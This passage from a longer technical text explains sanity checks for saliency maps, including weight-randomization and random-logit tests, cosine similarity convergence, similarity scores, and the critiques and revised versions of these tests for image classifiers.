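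- The gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0.3, −1.7).
- The guided backpropagation map changes from (1, 1) to (0.3, 0.3), which is the same picture after rescaling.
- The z+ map changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.7, −0.7), which is the same picture with the colours swapped.

In such a small network the result depends on the draw. Two positive random weights would have changed all three maps.

### How similar are two maps?

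A real map has thousands of pixels, so comparing two maps requires a similarity score. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map's values to lie between −1 and 1 and used four scores.

Two of the measures are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. One version ranks the signed scores and the other ranks their absolute values. For the maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1), the signed version is 0.2 and the absolute version is 1, because each pixel matters equally in both maps but the second and third pixels count for the class in one map and against it in the other.

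The third score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps in small windows, here 5 × 5 pixels, and averages the results. For a window in which the two maps have means μ_a and μ_b, variances s_a² and s_b², and covariance s_ab, it is

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c_1)(2s_ab + c_2) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c_1)(s_a² + s_b² + c_2))

Identical windows have an SSIM of 1. The small constants c_1 and c_2 prevent division by zero, but they also raise SSIM wherever both maps are nearly blank. With the usual settings for values between −1 and 1, c_2 is 0.0036. If both maps have mean zero in a window and are uncorrelated there, SSIM is about 0.02 when their standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.95 when they are 0.01. Two maps with large empty areas can therefore get a high SSIM even if their few bright pixels differ.

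The fourth score compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The gradients here are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the network's gradient. The software divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' histograms. It responds to the position and direction of edges. The standard version treats opposite directions as the same, so reversing the sign of a whole map doesn't change the score.

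Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find the baseline score for an unrelated map. For the gradient, gradient ⊙ input and integrated gradients, all four average scores were within 0.005 of zero. A baseline near zero is right for maps that turn into noise, but too low for a method that multiplies by the input, because both maps being compared are multiplied by the same image.

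Cosine similarity, another common measure, is high even between unrelated maps if they have no negative scores. It is about 0.75, for example, when both maps' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after all the weights in a vision transformer were replaced, the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of one map was still 0.963. But the rank correlation between the two versions' patch scores was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

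### The results of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on two small networks, one convolutional and one dense. They trained each small network on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. In Inception v3 they replaced the weights, biases and batch normalisation values with random numbers in 17 steps. They drew the random numbers from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

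Gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same through the whole cascade and hardly changed when the researchers replaced any single layer. In another example, which used an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map of the trained network was almost indistinguishable from that of a completely random one.

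For gradient ⊙ input and integrated gradients, the result depended on which similarity score was used. In the maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had random weights, and the absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this similarity. But the signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, its curves for these two methods coincided with the curve for the plain gradient. The two methods are therefore as sensitive to the weights as the gradient is, if the user looks at the signs.

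GradCAM passed, but it would have appeared to fail if judged by SSIM alone, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of guided backpropagation. This is probably because GradCAM maps are smooth and often blank over large areas, which raises SSIM.

### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights cannot classify anything, so it differs from a trained network in more than what it has learned. In their companion test, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that two trained networks of the same design produced for the same test images. They trained the first network on the correct labels. For the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images at random and trained the network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

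If a map looks the same for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels, it cannot explain how the images relate to the true labels, because the second network was never trained on those labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an unchanged map explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

They ran this test on the small networks, and the results were close to those of the first test. Maps from the gradient and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, changed substantially. GradCAM maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive scores, so a viewer could have accepted the maps as sensible. In the gradient ⊙ input and integrated gradients maps, many signs changed but the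 digit kept its shape.

Passing both tests shows only that a map depends on the weights and on the labels. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task. The meaning of a failure is also disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes specially designed tasks in which guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

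### Asking about a different class

Sixt and colleagues used a simpler test, the random logit test, which does not change the network. They computed one map for the correct class of an image and another for a randomly chosen class, and compared the two by SSIM. The two computations use the same weights, activations and masks. They differ only in the vector v_k at the start of the backward pass and, for methods that multiply by the logit, in the logit.

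This directly tests whether a map is class-insensitive. It also avoids the main complication of the randomization test, because the activations cannot cause any difference between the maps. But maps that differ are not necessarily correct, and classes that rely on the same features should have similar maps. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most randomly chosen ones have little to do with the image, so shared features do not easily explain a similarity very close to 1.

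### Following random signals through the layers

Both of these tests compare finished maps, so they cannot tell at which layer the information disappears. Sixt and colleagues therefore introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC), which works as follows:

1. Choose an image and a late layer k, and run the network forward as usual.
2. Draw a random vector v_1 with one normally distributed entry for each neuron of layer k.
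3. Put v_1 in place of the relevance at layer k, and pass it back by the rules of the method.
4. Do the same with a second random vector, v_2.
5. At every layer on the way down, compute the cosine of the angle between the two signals.

The starting vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 entries, their cosine is typically around 0.03. If the chain down to some layer has rank 1, both signals arrive there as multiples of the same vector, so their cosine is 1, or −1 if they arrive with opposite signs. Both values indicate the same collapse. Conversely, if enough independent starting vectors all arrive pointing the same way, the chain has rank 1.

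The signals (1, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.8) start with a cosine similarity of −0.10. Repeatedly applying the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), which illustrated the collapse of positive chains, raises it to 0.68 after one layer, 0.96 after two and 0.9996 after four.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed a separate cosine at each grid position, comparing how the two signals are divided among the channels there, and reported the median. CSC can therefore be 1 everywhere even when the later layers still determine which region is bright, as can happen when different layers use different LRP rules. The random logit test compares whole maps, so it would detect this difference.

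The input-layer values also need careful interpretation. The cosine jumps at this last step because each pixel has only three channels, so two signals have few dimensions in which to differ.

### Why not compute the singular values?

The theory suggests a more obvious measure. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together and compute the ratio σ1/σ2 of the product.

Sixt and colleagues decided against this because the product is large and its singular values are costly to compute. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions with 512 channels, or 100,352 values, and a colour image has 150,528. The matrix that connects them has about 15 billion entries and fills roughly 60 gigabytes. Building it column by column takes 100,352 backward passes, and the work starts again for the next image, because the masks or shares are different. CSC needs two backward passes for each pair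 of signals. (A chain that starts at the logits is more manageable, with 1,000 columns and 150 million entries.)

The two measures don't always agree. If a chain has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1, the ratio is 10, a strong preference for one direction, yet the cosine between two returning signals is typically below 0.1 because the 999 weaker directions together carry more of a random signal than the strong one does. If a chain has two equal singular values and all the others are zero, the ratio is 1 even though the chain has removed almost all of the signal. Two random signals then end up in the same plane, with a median cosine of about 0.7 in absolute value, so CSC reflects the loss at least partly.

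### The results of 2020

Sixt and colleagues tested three networks, chosen to differ in depth and design:

- a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10,
- VGG-16, which has three dense layers and no skip connections,
- ResNet-50, which has skip connections, batch normalisation and a single dense layer.

The last two were standard ImageNet classifiers. The researchers used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image for CSC, which gave 1,000 convergence paths.

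In the random logit test, the converging methods produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and the random one, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Sixt and colleagues used the z+ rule, one of the converging methods, with VGG-16 to explain the class "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to lie between 0 and 1, the difference between them had an L1 norm (a measure based on absolute differences) of only 0.000371.

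The parameter randomization test produced the same two groups. For the converging methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascade had randomized the dense layers and reached the convolutional ones. A random last layer can reverse the sign of a z+ map, as in the two-input network. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher score. Without this step, a swap of colours would have counted as sensitivity to the weights. They found the same grouping in ResNet-50.

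The 2018 study reported failures only for guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM. Sixt and colleagues also found failures for the z+ rule and the methods based on it (deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation), LRP-αβ with common settings, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet and RectGrad. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. DeepLIFT passes back differences between the image and a reference input, and its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

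CSC reached at least 0.99 for every method except basic LRP and DeepLIFT. The z+ rule and PatternNet converged fastest, while PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50 but less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median CSC for the z+ rule was above 1 − 10⁻⁶, so shallow networks can also be affected, although the theorem assumes an infinite chain.

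Cosines of 0.99 and 1 − 10⁻⁶ are further apart than they look. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and two signals of equal length at that angle differ by 14% of their length. At 1 − 10⁻⁶, the angle is less than a tenth of a degree. A method that only just reaches 0.99 has lost most of the information about the later layers, but a careful comparison of two maps may still detect what remains.

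Sixt and colleagues also tested the theory's explanation for DeepLIFT's success, which is the exchange between positive and negative contributions. They removed this exchange, which splits the backward pass into two separate chains that should each converge. The altered version converged about as fast as the z+ rule, although numerical problems produced a cosine of 0 in the first layers of ResNet-50. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a comparison between existing methods, which differ in many ways at once.

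### A bug in the guided backpropagation results

Sixt and colleagues obtained guided backpropagation maps that did not match those published in 2018. They confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had left the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps identical when the cascade reached the early layers.

The bug exaggerated how little guided backpropagation maps depend on the weights. Sixt and colleagues also found that the map stays the same when the last layer of VGG-16 is random, so the finding about the later layers still holds. But the stronger claim that the maps do not depend on the weights at all is no longer supported. It also conflicts with an experiment by Nie and colleagues, in which the map changed as more convolutional layers received trained weights. If the same code produced the X-ray maps, the near-perfect match between the trained and random networks is also doubtful.

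Summaries of the 2018 study rarely make this distinction. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still described the failure of guided backpropagation as the study's most discussed result.

### Which findings have held?

Later tests confirm that multiplying by the input preserves the look of a map. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), Gupta and Arora repeated the cascade on VGG networks. LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks had random weights. In a version of the shuffled-label test, the gradient ⊙ input map of a digit 3 kept the shape of the 3. Maps from the method they propose, which compares the maps of all classes, lost most of this structure in both tests.

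*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* measured the effect of the multiplication by running the cascade on an Inception network and computing integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − x′). Without it, SSIM was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step on. The signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero after the first step in both versions, as it had in 2018. The study is small, with ten random draws per layer for one image and a check on ten images, but it changes only the multiplication. The factor made little difference in a text classifier, because the software adds up the scores within each token, which cancels much of the input's pattern.

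More recent work finds the same kind of similarity in LRP methods. *Playing the network backward* reports that LRP-ε maps of VGG-16 kept a rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG correlation of 0.457 with the original maps after all the weights were randomized. LRP-ε is basic LRP with a constant ε in the denominator. For small ε it is close to gradient ⊙ input, so some remaining similarity is expected.

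The scores also continue to disagree. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, an attribution method based on splitting a network into two parts, by replacing the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. Only SSIM showed a change in that test, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. SplitLRP would belong with the sensitive methods of 2020 if judged by SSIM alone, but with the insensitive ones if judged by the other scores. An SSIM range from one study therefore can't be used as the passing threshold in another.

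*Playing the network backward* also proposes comparing the backward passes of the trained and randomized networks rather than their maps. It describes each backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the input, and measures the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no route in common.

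Suppose two hidden units each split their relevance equally between two inputs. If one network sends all the relevance through the first unit and another sends it all through the second, both maps are (0.5, 0.5), but the networks share no route and the distance is 1.

In the experiments, the distance rose as soon as the last layer was randomized and soon levelled off near its value for a fully random network. This early rise follows partly from the definition, because every route begins in the last layer, so replacing that layer's weights changes the distribution regardless of the other layers. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value. The distance can reveal a change in the calculation behind a map, but a user who has only the map still cannot see that change, and the researchers accept that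 the maps still fail.

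## What can a weight randomization test not show?

A method can fail the parameter randomization test and still find the pixels that a network relies on. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and concluded that researchers read too much into the test. Five of the six authors (all except Weber) also helped develop LRP, which does badly on the test.

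### Maps that fail one test and pass another

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which hides the parts of an image that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
2. Find the 30 square regions, each 15 pixels wide, with the highest average score in the map.
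3. Replace these regions one after another with the same regions of the blurred copy, and record the probability of the explained class after each replacement.

Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image stays closer to a real photograph than it would with random pixels. A map is better if the probability falls faster.

One study compared attribution methods on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient ⊙ input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test on the same networks, guided backpropagation did worse than all three of those methods.

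In the supplement, Binder and colleagues repeated the occlusion test with regions 8 pixels wide, with 4,000 more ImageNet images, and with 5,000 images each from the photograph collections MSCOCO and PASCAL VOC. LRP also outperformed the gradient methods on MSCOCO. They explained the correct class for each ImageNet image and the highest-scoring class for each MSCOCO image.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test has its own weakness. A partly blurred photograph is not a realistic input, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it responds to the original. Different ways of hiding a region also give different results. Binder and colleagues argue that occlusion at least tests the trained network that people will use, rather than a randomized one that nobody would use.

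### Noise gets the best score

One reason for the conflict is the way the randomization test compares maps. Its usual similarity score, SSIM, depends on the covariance of the two maps within small windows. Binder and colleagues consider all pairs of maps whose expected covariance is not negative. Among these, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

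c_2 / (s_a² + s_b² + c_2)

where s_a² and s_b² are the variances of the two maps and c_2 is a small constant. This is what remains of the factor that contains the covariance, and the other factor, which compares the means, cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. The bound is close to zero unless both maps are nearly blank.

Two maps of independent random numbers have a covariance of about zero. So a program that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get the best expected score in a test that rewards low similarity. The supplement proves the same for the Spearman rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

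Noise can also hide a method's insensitivity to the weights. Suppose a method's map is a pattern that does not depend on the weights, plus noise with three times the pattern's variance. If randomizing the weights replaces the noise with independent noise, the correlation between the old and new maps is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Without noise, it would be 1. The noisy method looks much more sensitive, although the readable part of its map is just as insensitive.

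Work on shattered gradients showed that gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in a weight randomization test. But the same network and image always give the same map, so any change after randomization comes from the weights. The change is therefore evidence that the map depends on the weights, but its size is a poor measure of how well the map explains the network.

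### What remains after the top layers are random

The randomized network also keeps the trained weights in its lower layers. The network computes f(x) = g(φ(x)) before and after randomization, where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper layers, and only the weights of g are randomized. If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score of zero in both cases, which makes the two maps more alike.

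Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, replaced the rest with five sets of random weights, and computed LRP maps with a mixture of rules. Both before and after randomization, the outlines of a fish and of the fingers around it stood out, while the surface of a lake and areas of grass had low scores. Maps that explained the activations of layer 12, without the upper layers, showed similar patterns.

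This argument holds strictly only for pixels that the lower layers do not respond to at all. For other pixels, a random g can change the scores by any amount. So the argument establishes that some similarity is legitimate, but it does not establish how much.

A theorem about strong and weak activations fills part of this gap. Take a neuron in the first randomized layer. It receives n_L strong activations and n_S weak ones, and each strong activation is at least K times as large as each weak one. The new weights are normally distributed with mean zero. If the strong activations together contribute a positive amount to the neuron's sum, the probability that the weak ones contribute at least as much is no more than

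1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K √(n_L / n_S))

Each group's total is normally distributed with mean zero, and its typical size depends on the group's activations. The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution, and the formula gives the upper tail of that distribution.

For groups of equal size, the probability is at most 15% if K is 2 and 3% if K is 10. The bound is higher when weak activations outnumber strong ones, rising to 25% if K is 10 and there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them rather low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are zero and contribute nothing.

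Binder and colleagues need one more property to connect activations to maps. If two inputs connect only to the same neuron and both contribute positively to it, the one with the larger contribution must get the larger absolute score. They prove that this holds for gradient ⊙ input, LRP-β and Shapley values (the effect of adding a feature, averaged over all orders of adding features). Regions with strong activations should then stand out in the map whatever random weights lie above them. The plain gradient lacks this property because it does not multiply by the activations.

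The theorem covers a single neuron, and it limits the size of the scores but not their signs. A strongly activated channel can count for the class before randomization and against it afterwards, so a signed map may still change completely. Gradient ⊙ input, for example, has the required property, yet the signed rank correlation of its maps fell to about zero once the top layers were random. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why z+ maps stayed the same under the same randomization.

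### Skip connections

In a residual network, replacing the weights of one block leaves the skip path around it intact. If the layers above the block are approximately linear, the output splits into two terms:

f(x) = A(x, θ) + B(x)

If a network's output is the sum of two terms, A and B, and only A depends on the randomized weights θ, then any attribution method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms produces a map that is also a sum of a part for A and a part for B. Randomizing θ does not change the part for B. A method could only score better on the test by explaining B incorrectly, for example by adding noise to B's part of the map.

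When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with their original values. Replacing the weights of a layer in the last block hardly changed the LRP map. Most of the map's relevance came through the skip path, and only the weaker part that came through the path with weights changed much.

This is a good defence of a map that stays the same when one middle layer is random. It does not extend to the cascade, which randomizes the last layer first, because no skip connection bypasses that layer. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.001, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, as soon as the cascade had randomized one layer. A map that stays the same at this step does not reflect the change in the output.

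Binder and colleagues agree with the test's premise that changing a network's parameters should change its predictions, which should change its maps. But they conclude that the similarity score should serve only as a binary test of whether randomization affects a map, not as a way to discriminate between methods. An SSIM of 0.4 after randomization is therefore no reason to prefer a method over one that scores 0.6.

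They also suggest making the scores more informative by counting only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, or by leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. These corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every network.

### The dispute over signs

Objections to how the test compares maps predate this work. Adebayo and colleagues first reported in a workshop paper that random and trained networks have similar maps, based on a comparison of absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About* that taking absolute values had produced the result for integrated gradients, a method they had helped invent. When they repeated the cascade on a small convolutional network with 50 MNIST digits and kept the signs, the Spearman correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to zero.

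They found that the black background was a second cause. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, so they always get a score of zero. Zero is the lowest possible score in a map of absolute values, so the background pixels tie for the lowest rank in every map. This makes the rank correlation high even if the scores on the digit are unrelated. For two maps with independent random scores, the correlation is about 0.86 if half the pixels are zero in both, and 0.98 if 80% are.

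When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer and settled at around 0.4. They show that multiplying by the image would produce about this value. If the integrated gradients of the random network are the image times a random vector, the average correlation between two such maps is 0.424.

They also drew positive and negative scores separately. Parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers were randomized, and the randomized maps looked disconnected, whereas the original ones highlighted whole strokes. In the random networks, the scores in each map added up to nearly zero, because integrated gradients scores sum to the difference between two logits and both were small. The display rescales every map, so a viewer cannot see this.

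The objection holds for integrated gradients, and the later study by Adebayo and colleagues reported rank correlations with and without signs. But Sundararajan and Taly tested only one method on one dataset, and they say they have not shown local explanation methods to be trustworthy. Keeping the signs does not help the z+ rule, because all the scores in a z+ map have the same sign as the logit, so the map has no pattern of signs that could change.

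### Results depend on the task

The images in a test can also make a method look insensitive. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld treat the randomization test as an experiment on cause and effect. Let S be the saliency map, and let M be 1 for the trained network and 0 for the random one. The quantity of interest for an image x is

E[S | x, do(M = 1)] − E[S | x, do(M = 0)]

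where "do" means that the experimenter sets M directly. To reject a method as insensitive to the network, we would need to know that this difference is zero in general. But the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter shows it, so a small difference may be due to the task.

In ordinary photographs, the object that determines the label is usually also the most visible thing. A method that highlights visible objects then gives similar maps for a trained and a random network, and the trained network's map may be right. If the label instead depends on a small mark in the corner, next to a large irrelevant digit, the right map for the trained network differs from one that outlines the digit, so the test can detect whether the method responds to training. Yona and Greenfeld argue that there is no reason to use only natural tasks when the aim is to rule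 out a method.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test does not prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general. It shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's structure alone can produce what looks like an explanation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, where findings for images did not carry over directly to text.

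These results rule out sweeping statements such as "guided backpropagation ignores the weights". They are less useful for explaining a photo classifier, because the method did fail on photographs.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström and colleagues developed two new versions of the test to deal with noise and the order of randomization. They presented an early form at a workshop as *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Weber and Lapuschkin, who were part of this group, also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.

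The smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT) adds random noise to the image N times, averages the N resulting maps, and then compares the averaged maps of the trained and randomized networks. Averaging removes much of the noise in the maps. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50 because larger values changed the results little.

With N = 50, the SSIM of the gradient methods rose strongly, while that of the z+ rule and guided backpropagation barely changed. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they are. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

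Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and calculates how much more complex the map becomes:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map of the trained network, ê is the map of the random one, and ξ is the entropy of a 100-bin histogram of a map's scores. Entropy is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread out. If 90% of the scores in e are in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the scores in ê are spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the relative increase is about 3.3. A random network's output is close to a guess, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map of it to contain less information and have higher entropy.

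In a test of ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, no method was best on all four, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

This reversal needs cautious interpretation, because a histogram doesn't show where the scores are. If a map moved from a dog to a cat but kept the same distribution of scores, Efficient MPRT would give zero, the value for no change. The test also randomizes every layer at once, so a high value may come entirely from the early layers. This may well explain the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps Nie and colleagues had found to depend on the convolutional layers but hardly on the dense ones.

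As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a map of random numbers, which should rank last. It usually ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings it still beat LRP-ε, GradCAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin.

Hedström and colleagues also scored each version of the test on how stable it is under small disturbances and how strongly it reacts to large ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74. At least one new version beat the original in all 16 comparisons, though by as little as 0.001, and not every difference was statistically significant. They conclude that no single metric is enough to judge a method.

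*REPEAT* (2024) uses Efficient MPRT because the original test takes a lot of computation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote sensing images, combines Efficient MPRT with the random logit test, which can detect a map that ignores the class. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the original test and still treats a complete change of the map as the ideal, although a faithful map may not change completely if part of the network is unchanged.

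Researchers also still disagree about guided backpropagation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, acknowledges that the method does well on other metrics but argues that it cannot help users understand a model's behaviour.

### Do the criticisms reach the rank-1 argument?

Binder and colleagues mention only Sixt and colleagues' advice to discard methods that fail the randomization test. They do not discuss the rank-1 theorem, which concerns the matrices of the propagation rule, or cosine similarity convergence (CSC), which tracks two random signals back through a trained network. CSC does not use randomized weights, SSIM or absolute values.

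Noise makes signals less alike, so it cannot explain a CSC close to 1, or the SSIM close to 1 that the converging methods had in the random logit test. It could explain differences among the other methods in that test, whose SSIM ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, because a lower value may just mean a noisier map.

Strong activations are a more serious alternative explanation for the convergence, but the evidence from basic LRP counts against it. The z+ rule gives larger shares to strongly activated neurons, and this alone might lead two unrelated signals to the same neurons. Basic LRP multiplies by the same activations, yet its signals did not converge. The z+ rule differs from basic LRP only in leaving out negative contributions, which is the cause of convergence according to the theorem.

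Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing the layers from the bottom up changed the maps of the z+ rule and guided backpropagation, while randomizing from the top down hardly changed them. This fits the rank-1 account. If a z+ chain has converged, the early layers determine the pattern that reaches the pixels, so new weights there should change the map. The evidence is indirect, because new early weights also change every later activation.

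Hedström and colleagues state that all the methods they tested pass the binary test, because all the maps changed to some degree. A map that ignores the last layers could also pass, so anyone reporting a binary result has to specify which layers were randomized.

Sixt and colleagues measured CSC in three image classifiers, which limits what they can claim about other tasks. The speed of convergence depends on the learned weights and the activations, so networks trained for other tasks could lose the information more slowly.

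The occlusion results are also compatible with rank-1 convergence, because a map that ignores the class can still highlight the main object in a photograph, and hiding that object lowers the probability of the right class. A stricter test would use photographs with two objects and check whether hiding the regions highlighted for "cat" changes the cat logit more than the dog logit. The ImageNet and MSCOCO experiments used explanations for only one class per image, so they don't test this. Sixt and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the z+ maps of the two classes were almost identical, so the test would hide nearly the same regions for both.

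## Do two networks that compute the same function get the same map?

Weight randomization tests change a network's outputs and check whether its maps change too. The reverse comparison uses two networks with different weights that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues call such networks functionally equivalent. They require an attribution method to give both networks the same map, which they call implementation invariance.

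The two-input network makes a simple test case. When x1 and x2 are both non-negative, as pixel intensities usually are, its output u1 − u2 equals x1. A network with a single layer and the weights (1, 0) also computes y = x1. At x = (1, 1), the two networks get these maps:

| Method | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ⊙ input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
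| Basic LRP | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The second input has no effect on the output of either network. In the two-layer network, guided backpropagation and the z+ rule still give it as much credit as the first input.

### The case for and against the requirement

Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, without reference to the calculation in between. They add that, in practice, a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent its function. Several settings of the weights then give the same function, and the random start of training can determine which one it reaches. A map that differs between these settings therefore partly reflects which weights training happened to reach.

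Gradients meet the requirement automatically, because a function's outputs fix its slopes. LRP and DeepLIFT replace slopes with ratios of finite quantities, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the chain rule fails for such ratios. The formula they print to show this is actually an identity for single numbers, since the change in the middle quantity cancels. The failure arises when a neuron has several inputs, as in their example:

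f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks f and g both output zero when x1 is below 1, and otherwise their expressions are the same. At x = (3, 1) both output 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g.

LRP gives the same two conflicting maps if its denominators leave out the biases. If the denominators include the biases, and the biases receive their own share of the relevance, basic LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks, as gradient ⊙ input does. The example is consistent with the proof that the two methods are equal in ReLU networks, and it shows that basic LRP is implementation invariant only if the software handles biases as that proof requires.

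Two implementation-invariant methods can give different maps for the same function. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Both methods are implementation invariant, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one to the other somewhat subjective.

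The main argument against the requirement is that a user may want to know how a particular network computes its output. The two-layer network adds x2 and then subtracts it, which matters to an engineer who wants to simplify or edit the network. An invariant map can't show this, because it must be the same as the map of the one-layer network. But the z+ map doesn't show it either, because a viewer who sees (0.5, 0.5) will conclude that x2 raises the output, not that the network cancels it. The argument is a good reason to inspect a network's hidden units, but it doesn't justify a pixel map that assigns relevance to an input that doesn't affect the output.

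### Rescaling a neuron

Some changes to the weights preserve the z+ map as well as the function. Choose a hidden neuron i, multiply its incoming weights (including its bias) by a positive constant c, and divide its outgoing weights by c. The neuron's activation becomes

ReLU(c Σ_j w_ij h_j) = c ReLU(Σ_j w_ij h_j) = c h_i

because ReLU passes positive multiples through. The contribution to a neuron m in the next layer is then (w_mi / c)(c h_i) = w_mi h_i, as before. Nothing changes in the later layers.

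The gradient also stays the same. The mask does not change, because multiplying by c cannot change the sign of the neuron's sum. The signal g_i that comes back to the neuron is now g_i / c, and the incoming weights multiply it by c again:

(c w_ij)(g_i / c) = w_ij g_i

The z+ rule uses the weights only in products with activations. For the shares that neuron i passes down, the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

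[c w_ij h_j]⁺ / Σ_k [c w_ik h_k]⁺ = [w_ij h_j]⁺ / Σ_k [w_ik h_k]⁺

The share that neuron i receives from neuron m depends on the contribution w_mi h_i, which has not changed. Every matrix Z_l⁺ therefore stays the same, and so does the map.

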